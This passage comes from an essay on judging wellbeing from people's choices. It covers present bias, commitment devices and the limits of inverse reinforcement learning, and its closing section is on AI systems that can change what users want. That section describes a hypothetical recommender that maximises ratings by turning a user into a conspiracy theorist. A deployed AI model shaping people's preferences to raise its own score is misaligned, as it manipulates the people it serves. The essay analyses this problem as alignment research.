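Any payment between 4 and 8 makes her better off at all three times, so the test favours sleep. She values the episode at only 2 but needs more than 4 to give it up, because at night she also gives half weight to the money she will be without tomorrow.

This test can reject a choice even when plans and choices agree. Suppose someone has no present bias and a δ of 0.7. At night she values the episode at 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4, and she was already looking forward to it the day before. But the next day she would still pay up to 8 to have slept, and that night she would accept anything above about 1.3 to sleep instead. Rasmusen regards this as an advantage of his approach, because it can justify discouraging a vice without assuming that people are inconsistent. However, the approach requires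 treating tomorrow's self almost as another person.

The test also depends on which self has the money. If the woman has borrowed and spent tomorrow's income, tomorrow's self has nothing to offer. If she is saving, she has decided that an extra pound is worth at least as much tomorrow as tonight, so an offer of tomorrow's money won't tempt her. Rasmusen shows that in this case the test supports a ban on a vice only if the person is present-biased, since an earlier self might then be willing to pay.

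Another difficulty is that the payment never happens. If someone switches off the television, the woman at night loses 2 and gets nothing in return. Even if this is a step towards a change that would benefit all her selves, it may not be an improvement, as an example from Rasmusen shows. Smith has a dog and would prefer a cat, Jones has a cat and would prefer a dog, and neither wants both because the animals would fight. A swap would please both men, but if Smith sends Jones the dog and they stop there, both are worse off than before.

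### Following choices only where they agree

Bernheim and Rangel judge wellbeing without weighing one self against another. In their framework, an option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances of the choice, including its timing, its wording and which option is the default. They then count x as better for her.

A woman who can block her television a day in advance chooses sleep, but at night, with both options open, she chooses to watch an episode. Because she sometimes chooses each option over the other, Bernheim and Rangel's relation doesn't rank them. More data of the same kind wouldn't change this, because Bernheim and Rangel want a standard that never overrules a choice, and any ranking here would overrule one.

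Bernheim and Rangel conclude that anyone who wants guidance from her choices has to treat their timing as a circumstance, rather than as part of the option, and accept that the guidance conflicts. Making the timing part of the option would remove the conflict, because "sleep, chosen at breakfast" and "an episode, chosen at eleven" are different options, and she can choose each on a different occasion without contradicting herself. But her choices would then give no guidance to someone who has to decide for her. That person can offer only sleep or an episode *chosen by someone else*, and she has never chosen between those.

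The relation has two attractive properties. First, it can't form a cycle, unlike the Pairwise Dominance principle that Bykvist rejected. If a were unambiguously chosen over b, b over c, and c over a, she couldn't choose any of them when all three were available, but she has to choose something. Second, it ranks at least as many pairs of options as any other relation that never overrules a choice.

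It can also give useful partial answers. Bernheim describes someone who is willing to accept between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on the circumstances. Owning it is then worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her, which is precise enough for some decisions.

With present bias, though, partial answers become vague quite quickly. Suppose a person with a β of 0.5 can have 4 units of pleasure today or 10 the day after tomorrow. If she can bind herself today, she waits, because she values the later 10 at 0.5 × 10 = 5. But suppose she can't bind herself, and tomorrow she will also be able to take 5.1 immediately. She knows she would take it, since 5.1 is more than 5. So today she compares 4 with 0.5 × 5.1 = 2.55, and takes the 4. She chooses the 10 in the first case and the 4 in the second, although both were available each time, so the relation can't rank them.

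Bernheim and Rangel prove that when δ is 1, a single later benefit beats an immediate one in every possible arrangement only if it is still larger after we multiply it by β once for *each* period of delay. The 10 becomes 2.5, so it beats an immediate 2 but not an immediate 4. If periods are days and β is 0.95, a benefit thirty days away keeps only about 21% of its value. They acknowledge that the relation may then be informative about short-term procrastination but not about saving for retirement.

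### Discarding mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel would let an observer discard some choices before applying the relation, but only with evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Discarding choices can only make the relation rank more pairs. Their standard example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step into the road, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. The observer should infer these visitors' preferences from what they do when they notice the traffic, because stepping out without seeing it doesn't show that they want to be hit.

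Bernheim later set two conditions for calling a choice a mistake. The person's understanding of her options has to conflict with information she already has, and there has to be another option that she would choose if she understood them correctly. He imagines Norma, who prefers apples to pears and bananas to apples. She once looked into a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, but now misremembers the pears as bananas and picks the yellow box. Her choice is a mistake because she would pick the red box if she looked again. If she preferred pears to apples, picking the yellow box would not be a mistake, despite her false memory. This definition avoids the common circular reasoning in which economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with "true preferences" and then infer true preferences from the choices that weren't mistakes.

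Evidence about which choices to disregard can come from outside economics. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so it malfunctions when a user encounters cues associated with the drug. They would therefore disregard choices addicts make around such cues and rely on other choices, such as commitments made in advance.

Whether watching the late-night episode is a mistake in this sense depends on what the woman believes at eleven o'clock. If she thinks she will feel fine in the morning, despite years of experience to the contrary, her choice is suspect. If she correctly predicts how tired she will be and watches anyway, it isn't a mistake. Her plans could be mistaken too. At breakfast she might forget how much she enjoys the series, and then an observer should discard the plan instead.

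Asking a person which of her choices should count doesn't resolve the conflict between them, because she has to answer at a particular time. If she answers in advance, she is as far from the episode as when she made the plan, so her answer can't tell us whether distance improves her judgement. Asking which of her answers to trust raises the same problem. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that her choice about which choices should count is just another choice.

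### Commitments that benefit every self

The Pareto criterion gave no ranking for a single night. It can be more informative about a long series of choices, because at each point in time a person may lose more from her other selves' impatience than she gains from her own.

*Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2015) illustrates this with a fruit tree. At each decision point except the last, the tree bears one new fruit. The owner can eat it immediately or leave it to ripen until the next point, after which it rots. Suppose that an unripe fruit is worth 1 and a ripe one 2, with a β of 0.4 and a δ of 1. Before the first fruit appears, she wants to let every fruit ripen. But she eats each one as soon as it appears, because 1 is more than 0.4 × 2.

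With two decision points, there is only one fruit, and a commitment to wait makes her worse off at the first point (0.8 instead of 1). With three points, there are two fruits. At the first point, she compares:

- commitment: 0.4 × (2 + 2) = 1.6
- no commitment: 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4.

She would now rather be bound, even though it means going hungry at the first point. She also prefers the commitment at the second and third points, when she gets to eat the ripe fruit. So three decision points are enough to make the original plan better for every self than what she would otherwise do.

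The threshold depends on how strong the temptation is. With a β of 0.1, it rises from 3 decision points to 11. If ripe fruit is only a third better than unripe fruit, the threshold is 6 for a β of 0.4 and 29 for a β of 0.1. Caliendo and Findley also consider someone who has to make a cake last. If her β is between 0.2 and 0.8 and she doesn't otherwise discount the future, committing to equal slices benefits every self once there are enough decision points. That threshold is between 4 and 9, depending on β and on how much she cares about past slices. The published version of *Commitment and welfare* (2019) concludes that concern about unfairness to later selves may matter more when people make very few choices in sequence.

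The late-night episode turns out to be less straightforward than the tree. Compare watching on each of n nights with never watching. On the first night, tonight's episode is worth 2 and each later one −1, so watching every night is worth

2 − (n − 1) = 3 − n.

With four or more nights, she would prefer never to watch. But by the last night, the earlier nights are over. If she doesn't care about the past and is no longer tired from the night before, a commitment not to watch only loses her the 2 she would get from watching, however many nights came before. If she gives the past the same half weight as the future, watching on all n nights is worth 3 − n to her on *every* night, so the commitment benefits all her selves when there are four or more nights. The fruit tree example avoids this complication because at the last point she still eats a fruit that she left to ripen earlier.

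Caliendo and Findley's result also requires the selves to care about one another, and they assume that she correctly foresees her later choices. The original plan is better than having no commitment, but not every self likes it best. At the first point, she would most like to eat the first fruit immediately and commit to waiting for the rest.

### Is the early self arbitrary?

Critics of the first-self criterion object to giving one self priority merely because she came first. Caliendo and Findley quote Gul and Pesendorfer's complaint that it has a planner protecting the interests of "nonexistent former selves", and Ariel Rubinstein has asked why the first self's utility should be the basis for welfare at all. The commitment result partly answers this objection, because the plan need not harm later selves in a long enough series of choices like those about the tree. But the result doesn't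 help with a single late night or a big decision that someone makes once.

Bernheim and Rangel offer a different defence. Suppose we ignore choices people make in stages and keep only those that settle everything at once. If a person can trade a little more in one period for a little less in another, the best plans are then exactly those that maximise the first self's utility. This is because only the first self can choose between plans that differ in the first period. That period is over when the later selves arrive, so none of their choices can contradict hers. But she seems to prevail only because we can't find out what later selves would choose for a time that has passed, and nobody has shown that she is a better judge. The result also doesn't apply to a plain choice between an episode and sleep, which the woman can still make either way at night.

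One could also follow whatever a person chooses most often, but the result depends on how we count. The woman would choose sleep at any time on any earlier day and the episode only at night, which seems to favour sleep. She may still choose the episode more often in practice, because she faces the choice every night and is rarely asked in advance. Bernheim and Rangel add that the situation in which people judge best might be a rare one.

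The long-run criterion is less arbitrary, but it depends on treating β as a defect. In Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, there are six interpretations of the same present-biased choices. On one of them, people suffer from "future bias". They ought to discount by β again for each further period, but anxiety about distant prospects makes them give those prospects too much weight. With a β of 0.5, the true value of the episode a day ahead would be

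0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 8 = 1.

The woman would then be right to watch at night and wrong to plan on going to bed. Another interpretation is that her choices result from bargaining between two equally powerful selves, a patient planner and a doer who cares only about the present. At night the planner values the episode at −2 and the doer values it at 6, which averages to 2, so she watches. A day ahead the doer has nothing at stake and values it at 0, which brings the average to −1, so she plans to go to bed. All these interpretations predict the same behaviour. Bernheim doubts that brain scans could show which is right, because activity in a region that responds to delayed rewards might reflect either good sense or excessive worry.

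Bernheim also suspects that economists who use the long-run criterion everywhere may be "successful workaholics" who think other people should be more like them. He points out that people on their deathbeds tend to regret having worked too much. He accepts that addiction is a problem, but he bases this on specific evidence about how it distorts choices, not on the view that all present bias is a mistake.

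That seems right as a warning against relying on the formula alone. But a better argument for going to bed doesn't depend on which self came first. If the episode is worth 6 and the tiredness −8, and if it doesn't matter in itself when good and bad things happen, then the late night makes her life worse by 2. A day ahead, she ranks the options correctly because she gives the two effects equal weight. Someone who rejects the additive view could still dispute this, for instance if staying up meant finishing the series with a friend who was about to move abroad. In ordinary cases, though, the argument is fairly convincing.

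The same argument can count against an early plan. Rasmusen imagines someone who commits himself to climbing Mount Everest without oxygen in a year's time, just so he can boast about it at a party tonight. The first self gets what he wants, but one enjoyable evening is unlikely to be worth the danger and discomfort of the climb.

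## Inferring wellbeing from a record of choices

The case for going to bed rests on two numbers, 6 for the episode and −8 for the tiredness. An observer who has only a record of the woman's choices would have to infer those numbers, and the record also fits others, including some that would make staying up good for her.

### Two explanations of the same nights

Suppose she watches another episode on 88% of the nights in the record. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the episode must then lead by about 2 when she chooses. If it is worth 6 to her, she could get to that lead in two ways:

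- With a present-bias factor β of 0.5 and a cost of 8, the lead is 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2.
- With no present bias and a cost of 4, the lead is 6 − 4 = 2.

Both explanations give the same probability every night, so data from another thousand nights wouldn't favour either. But the undiscounted total is 6 − 8 = −2 under the first and 6 − 4 = +2 under the second. On the additive view, each late night therefore makes her life worse if the first explanation is right and better if the second is.

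These are two points in a range, because any β fits the record if the cost is 4/β.

| β | Cost of tiredness | Lead at night | Undiscounted total | Chance of choosing the episode a day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | −2 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2 | −4 | 0.17 |

The last column suggests a way to find out whether she has present bias, since β shrinks the pleasure and the tiredness equally when she chooses a day ahead. If someone offered her ten chances to block the television a day in advance, she would keep the episode about nine times if she had no present bias and about three times if her β was 0.5.

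But she might simply have changed her mind. Perhaps yesterday she thought the series was going downhill and expected only 3 from the next episode, and tonight, after a good cliffhanger, she expects 6. With no present bias and a cost of 4, she would value the episode at −1 yesterday and 2 tonight, the same values as someone with a β of 0.5 and a cost of 8. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) presents a model in which random variation in a person's discounting can also produce such reversals.

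It would help to ask her at eleven tonight about both tonight's episode and tomorrow's. If she were present-biased, she would choose tonight's with probability 0.88 and tomorrow's with probability 0.27. If she had come to like the series, she would choose each with probability 0.88. This assumes that she expects tomorrow's episode to be as good as tonight's, which the record doesn't show either.

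### What further choices can settle

In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025, text dated 2020), Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov consider people who make a series of choices and correctly foresee their own present bias. They prove that for every pair of discount factors β and δ, some set of utilities reproduces the choices exactly.

The proof works backwards from the last period, where there is no future to consider, so choices give the utilities directly. One period earlier, choices give the present utility plus the discounted value of the future. Once we pick β and δ, we can calculate that discounted value and subtract it to get the present utility. We can then repeat this for each earlier period, whichever β and δ we picked.

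So knowing how bad the tiredness was wouldn't be enough. If later choices showed that it was a loss of 8, a lead of 2 at night would mean that the episode was worth 2 + 8β. That is 6 if β is 0.5 and 10 if β is 1, and subtracting the 8 again gives an undiscounted total of −2 or +2.

Economists try to get around this by finding something that changes the future but not the present. An early meeting might make tiredness 4 units worse without making the episode less enjoyable. The lead for watching would then fall by 4β. If β is 0.5, the lead would fall to 0 and she would watch on 50% of such nights. If β is 1, it would fall to −2 and she would watch on 12%. The method fails if she spends the episode worrying about the meeting.

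Abbring and colleagues show that two such sources of evidence usually narrow β and δ to a finite number of pairs. In practice, though, researchers can estimate the product βδ much more precisely than either factor, because the two are largely interchangeable in the equations. Abbring and colleagues therefore suggest paying more attention to preference reversals and to people's willingness to restrict their own later choices. This is a good reason to think that a viewer's response to an offer to block the television would be more informative than another year of viewing records.

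Even when discounting is known, choices may not show *when* someone is well or badly off. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 result by the economists Magnac and Thesmar that covers this case. From behaviour alone, we can recover rewards only up to a *potential*, a number attached to each situation that shifts reward from one period to another without affecting any choice. The following cases all give the woman the same lead of 2 if she doesn't discount:

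| | During the episode | Next day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys it and pays for it later | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| She mildly enjoys it and it has no after-effects | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| She dislikes it but feels better the next day | −1 | 3 | 2 |

In the third case, watching television is like going to the dentist, in that the episode makes the hour itself worse for her. Her choices are the same in all three cases, so a record of them could show that watching is better for her overall but reveal almost nothing about her temporal wellbeing.

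### Inferring preferences and biases together

Computer scientists met the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning. Most early programs assumed that people plan optimally apart from random mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) objected in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that people often make systematic mistakes. If someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, a program that treats her mistakes as random may infer that she values smoking.

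They built a model that considers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In their examples, someone walks through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. Each restaurant has an immediate reward and a delayed one, so donuts can be tempting now and worse later. The person multiplies the value of a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), which can produce the same kind of reversal as present bias. She may be *naive*, failing to foresee her own temptations, or *sophisticated*, foreseeing them. The program starts with a range of possible values for all of these and calculates which combinations best explain her route.

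Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. A program that allows only for random slips has trouble explaining either route, because Alice should have gone straight to a nearer donut shop if she wanted donuts, and Beth should have taken the short route if she wanted the café.

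In a further test, someone went to a donut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model that didn't allow for time-inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. Since that range includes 50%, the study doesn't establish that most people would agree with the model, but it does show that many people don't assume that what someone chooses most often is what she values most.

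When people had seen two earlier trips that suggested Alice preferred the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation of her route. When people hadn't seen those trips or been told what she knew, they more often thought that she liked the second donut shop better or hadn't realised that the first was open.

Short records like these can also hide a long-term plan. A student might spend 99 days on dull revision to pass an exam on the hundredth. A program built on the assumption that she enjoys revision would predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A program that models her plan might get all 100 right, but it could easily do worse than 99 if its estimate of how much revision she thinks she needs is slightly wrong. Choosing the program with the better predictions would then favour the wrong account of what she wants. The mistake would matter if she could sit the exam early,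 because the first program would predict that she would keep revising.

Companies often have brief records of many people instead of a long record of one person. Even their long records tend to cover only what people do online, which might include the student's revision videos but not her exam.

### Any preferences fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that we can't infer what someone wants from her behaviour without making assumptions about how rational she is. They explain her behaviour with a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases. Any reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward function. More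 data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For the woman with the television, they include:

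- She wants nothing, and her planner makes her watch anyway.
- At each moment, she wants to do exactly what she does.
- At each moment, she wants to avoid what she does, and she always acts against her own wishes.

Any sensible explanation of her choices also has an opposite that is about equally simple. If the sensible explanation is that she wants to be rested and sometimes gives in to temptation, the opposite is that she wants the reverse of everything in the first explanation, but her planner reverses those wants before making the same plans. The opposite explanation predicts the same behaviour and adds very little to the length of the program, but someone who used it to help her would try to make her tired.

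These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation was only one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are *more* complex than the absurd ones. Their reason is that a full account of human bias needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

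The behaviour alone doesn't rule out the absurd explanations. People reject them because of what they already believe about human wants and weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions* and point out that people must share some of them, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. The assumptions might turn out to be few and modest. Just assuming that people usually do reasonably well at getting what they want would help a great deal.

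### Learning biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how well preferences can be inferred from such modest assumptions. The researchers simulated people who moved around a grid with rewards in some squares. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how these simulated people planned, and used it to infer which squares they wanted to reach. They then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by acting on those inferences.

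| Assumption about the simulated people | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| They plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| They plan well but make random errors | 79.7% |
| Unknown biases, but researchers know what they want in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Unknown biases, but they are close to perfect planners | 86.4% |
| Unknown biases, with neither of these starting points | 2.6% |

Learning people's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with some information about what people want or how well they plan. Without that information, the inferences were almost worthless, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

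Both starting points are harder to justify for wellbeing than for a grid. To know what someone wants in some tasks, the observer would already have to know how good some of her choices were for her. Assuming that she is close to a perfect planner takes for granted part of what the observer wants to find out. Shah and colleagues also had to assume that each person has the same biases in similar tasks, but someone might well be impatient about television and patient about her pension.

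The paper describes its findings as mixed, because the neural network was an imprecise planner. When a simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning method recovered 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the network trained on tasks with known rewards. The exact method did worse when its assumptions were wrong, and averaged 72% across all the simulated people.

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models a person as two systems. An impulsive system likes donuts. A deliberate system dislikes them and prefers a kale smoothie, but overruling the impulsive system takes mental effort. The simulated person usually walks around the donut to reach the kale, but eats the donut if she starts close to it. Even with plenty of data and the correct discount rates, a standard program for inferring preferences from choices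 still inferred that she liked donuts. An assistant that relied on this result would offer her donuts when, by the deliberate system's standard, she would be better off with nothing.

A program that allowed for both an impulsive and a deliberate system could infer each system's preferences if it had the right model of how they interact. But it couldn't show that the deliberate system represents the person's true interests. Peysakhovich explicitly assumes this. Someone who thought the impulsive system's pleasure also counted would draw different advice from the same correct inference.

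### Small errors about discounting

A nearly correct model of a person can still give badly wrong conclusions about what she wants, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank every way of behaving identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5. This holds for all the standard models of behaviour and in almost any environment.

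The late-night episode shows how this can happen. Suppose the woman has no present bias and doesn't discount at all, and that the episode is worth 6 and the tiredness −4. The observer wrongly assumes that she discounts the next day by 1%. Her lead of 2 then fits an episode worth 398 and tiredness of −400, because

398 − 0.99 × 400 = 2.

With her actual discount factor of 1, those rewards add up to −2. An error of one percentage point has turned a good choice into a bad one. Such a small error can have this effect because the inferred rewards can be arbitrarily large, provided that they nearly cancel out.

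An episode worth 398 isn't very plausible, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem. The observer would then need to be sure that the true reward function wasn't among those excluded. Their theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a typical small error is this harmful. But accurate predictions don't rule out a harmful error, because the wrong numbers predict her choices at night perfectly.

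Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about what a person's actions lead to. Errors about how noisy her choices are do no harm in the most common model, because they scale all the gaps between options without changing the ranking.

In a later paper, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider people who discount hyperbolically, by 1/(1 + t) for a delay of t. In their example, someone can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), and finally enjoy the benefits (30). At the start, the whole plan is worth

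−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so she would like to carry it out. Once she has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A *resolute* person sticks to the plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and doesn't use it. A sophisticated person sees this coming and never buys it, so her behaviour looks just like that of someone who doesn't care about being fit.

They prove that even if we know exactly how such a person discounts and have unlimited data about her behaviour, we generally can't work out what she should do under ordinary exponential discounting. The woman with the television is a simple example. If we know that her β is 0.5, her lead of 2 could come from an episode worth 6 followed by tiredness of −8, or from an episode worth 1 that leaves her feeling better by 2 the next day. Without discounting, the total is −2 in the first case and 3 in the second.

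An offer to block the television a day ahead would distinguish these cases, because she would value the episode at −1 in the first and 1.5 in the second. The theorem still holds, because it concerns behaviour in a fixed environment and the offer gives her a new choice. Research on standard discounting also suggests that observing choices in varied environments helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a proof that if a person's actions have sufficiently different effects in different environments, researchers can apply what they infer to new environments without fully determining the person's rewards.

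### Changed minds and noisy answers

All of these methods become harder to use if people's preferences change during recording. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people give different answers to the same question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including child dependents, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, in varying order so that people wouldn't recognise them.

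Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which took up to two weeks. On average, these 404 gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when each patient had several features in their favour.

These figures don't show that people change their minds, because the Bradley–Terry formula predicts similar figures for people who never do. Someone with fixed preferences would depart from her usual answer 20% of the time if her preferred patient led by about 1.4, and 6% of the time if the lead was about 2.8. The formula also predicts more reversals when the options are close, so Keswani and colleagues seem too quick to argue that the link between instability and difficulty rules out mere random noise.

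Other results provide better evidence of change. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, the models were less similar the further apart the sessions were. Fixed preferences with constant noise wouldn't produce this pattern, but the correlation was weak (−0.12), and tiredness or boredom might explain it. Since each repeated comparison appeared twice in a session, one could check whether people reversed themselves more often between sessions than within them. If they didn't, noise would be the more likely explanation.

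Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 participants who were unstable in both their repeated answers and their fitted models with the 147 who were stable in both. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group when a neural network was trained on each person's own answers, and 5 points higher when a single language model was trained on everyone's. In three out of four tests, networks trained on one session from the unstable group also made more errors as time passed.

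The correct response depends on why people's answers changed. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, which would be a reason to give their earlier answers more weight, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour their later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and should also ask people for their reasons. The participants were judging strangers' claims to a kidney, not their own wellbeing, but the same problem would arise if people were repeatedly asked what they wanted for themselves.

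Recent work in economics supports the warning about noise. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the claim that people have different preferences when they choose between two gambles than when they value each one. In about 70–80% of the experiments studied, more people chose the safer gamble than valued it more highly. Researchers have often concluded from such results that people have no stable preferences, or that one of the methods doesn't measure them properly.

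But stable preferences don't imply that the two proportions match. Suppose Ann slightly prefers the safer gamble. She chooses it 90% of the time but values it more highly only 55% of the time, because putting a value on a gamble is harder for her. Bob slightly prefers the riskier gamble. He chooses the safer one 40% of the time and values it more highly 10% of the time. Each has one consistent preference, with different amounts of noise in choosing and valuing. On average, they choose the safer gamble 65% of the time but value it more highly only 32.5% of the time.

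Even under their strictest assumptions about noise and differences between people, O'Donoghue and colleagues could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20% of 323 earlier experiments and 12% of 424 newer ones. But when they used the newer data to link each person's choices with her own valuations, and assumed that preferences and noise follow a normal distribution, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments, though with no consistent direction. They emphasise that any such rejection could mean that preferences are unstable or that the assumptions about noise are wrong.

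Some kinds of preference change might still be detectable from a record of choices. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) models preferences that evolve through feedback within the process being modelled, and proves that this feedback can produce patterns of choice that preferences changing for independent reasons cannot. With enough data, such a pattern could be evidence that someone's preferences had changed, and of how, but it wouldn't show whether the new preferences were a better guide to her wellbeing.

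### Assumptions from outside the record

Some of the missing assumptions are ordinary factual claims. An observer could test how tired a late night makes the woman, ask what she expects at eleven o'clock, or offer her commitments at different times. None of this would be conclusive, since her answers are also behaviour that someone has to interpret. But independent evidence that the harm from tiredness is about 8, for example, would count heavily against the explanation on which it is 4. An observer who thinks that people are moderately competent, want things within a normal range and don't change their minds every evening can also dismiss most of the absurd explanations.

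Other assumptions are about value, and more facts of this kind wouldn't settle them. Even if everyone agreed that the episode was worth 6, the tiredness −8 and β 0.5, they would still have to decide whether to remove the present bias when judging her wellbeing. They would also have to decide how much weight to give her old preferences if her preferences really had changed, and whether her lifetime wellbeing is the sum of her wellbeing at each moment.

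An observer who can't justify a single set of assumptions can still report how the conclusion depends on them. For the woman with the television, if the episode is worth 6 and her preferences are stable, staying up lowers the undiscounted total when β is below two thirds and raises it when β is higher. Readers told only that she prefers to watch wouldn't know that the conclusion depends on β.

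## Objectives for systems that can change what people want

An observer who misreads the woman's viewing record is wrong about her but doesn't change her preferences. The company that streams the series uses the same record to decide what to show her next, which can change what she wants.

Police training may also change Aneri's values, but nobody redesigns it each week to make her rate it more highly. A program that learns from people's reactions keeps whatever behaviour raised its score. It can raise the score by giving people more of what they want or by changing them to want what it can easily provide. The program's training rewards both equally, so a company could change its customers' preferences without meaning to.

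### A decision process with changing rewards

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, to study this problem. In the standard model, a system observes the state of the world, s, and takes an action, a, which leads with some probability to a new state, s′. One fixed reward function scores every step. The system learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward over a number of steps called the *horizon*.

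A *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* also includes the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects her judgement, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. It has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩:

- S, Θ and A are the possible states of the world, cognitive states and actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a turns s and θ into s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is how the person rates a step when her cognitive state is θ.

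The system's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world. She can also rate steps at which she would be in a different cognitive state, just as a sober person can have views about what she should do when drunk. The model can thus represent diachronic attitudes, which are attitudes held at one time about another, as Bykvist's matrix can.

Carroll and colleagues call a process *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under the preferences of every cognitive state the person could reach. Formally, no policy maximises the expected value of Σ R_θ(s, a, s′) for every θ in Θ.

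A designer who treats θ as part of the state of the world and uses a single reward function still has to decide whether to score a step by the person's view before it, during it or years later. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary process with a fixed reward function can represent any such choice, as long as it keeps the full history in the state and gives all the reward at the end.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

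In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if it showed them and has his original outlook if it did nothing. He rates the two actions as follows.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original view | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's view as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Bob originally wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he does become one, he wants the system always to show them to him, even if he later stops being one. These preferences conflict, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

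Suppose the system scores each step by the view Bob has at that step. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after, for a total of −100 + 100(n − 1) over n steps. Doing nothing scores 10n over the same period.

| Horizon | Always show | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

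Carroll and colleagues argue that concluding from these numbers that Bob is better off assumes both that the value of moments adds up and that his ratings before and after the change are on the same scale. Saying that Bob should have given a rating of −1,000 if he hated the prospect so much doesn't solve the problem. If his original self may exaggerate to get its way, so may the conspiracy theorist, and each could keep giving more extreme ratings to outweigh the other.

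The same numbers also fit a case in which influence seems much less sinister. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged when she is tired, but once she has energy she wants the nudges, even on tired days. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want the other system to convert Bob. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only the ratings and the effects of actions can give both answers. Adding detail could distinguish them, for example by recording that Bob's new beliefs are false. But someone has to know in advance which details matter, which is hard for a system that people use for everything.

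### The reluctant poet

An obvious remedy is to score everything by the preferences people had before the system influenced them. This protects Bob but works badly for Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

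If the assistant follows Derek's initial preferences, it should get him to write poetry and keep him writing it forever. He would then rate every step of his life at −10. Using his initial preferences doesn't even preserve them, because becoming a poet destroys his ambition.

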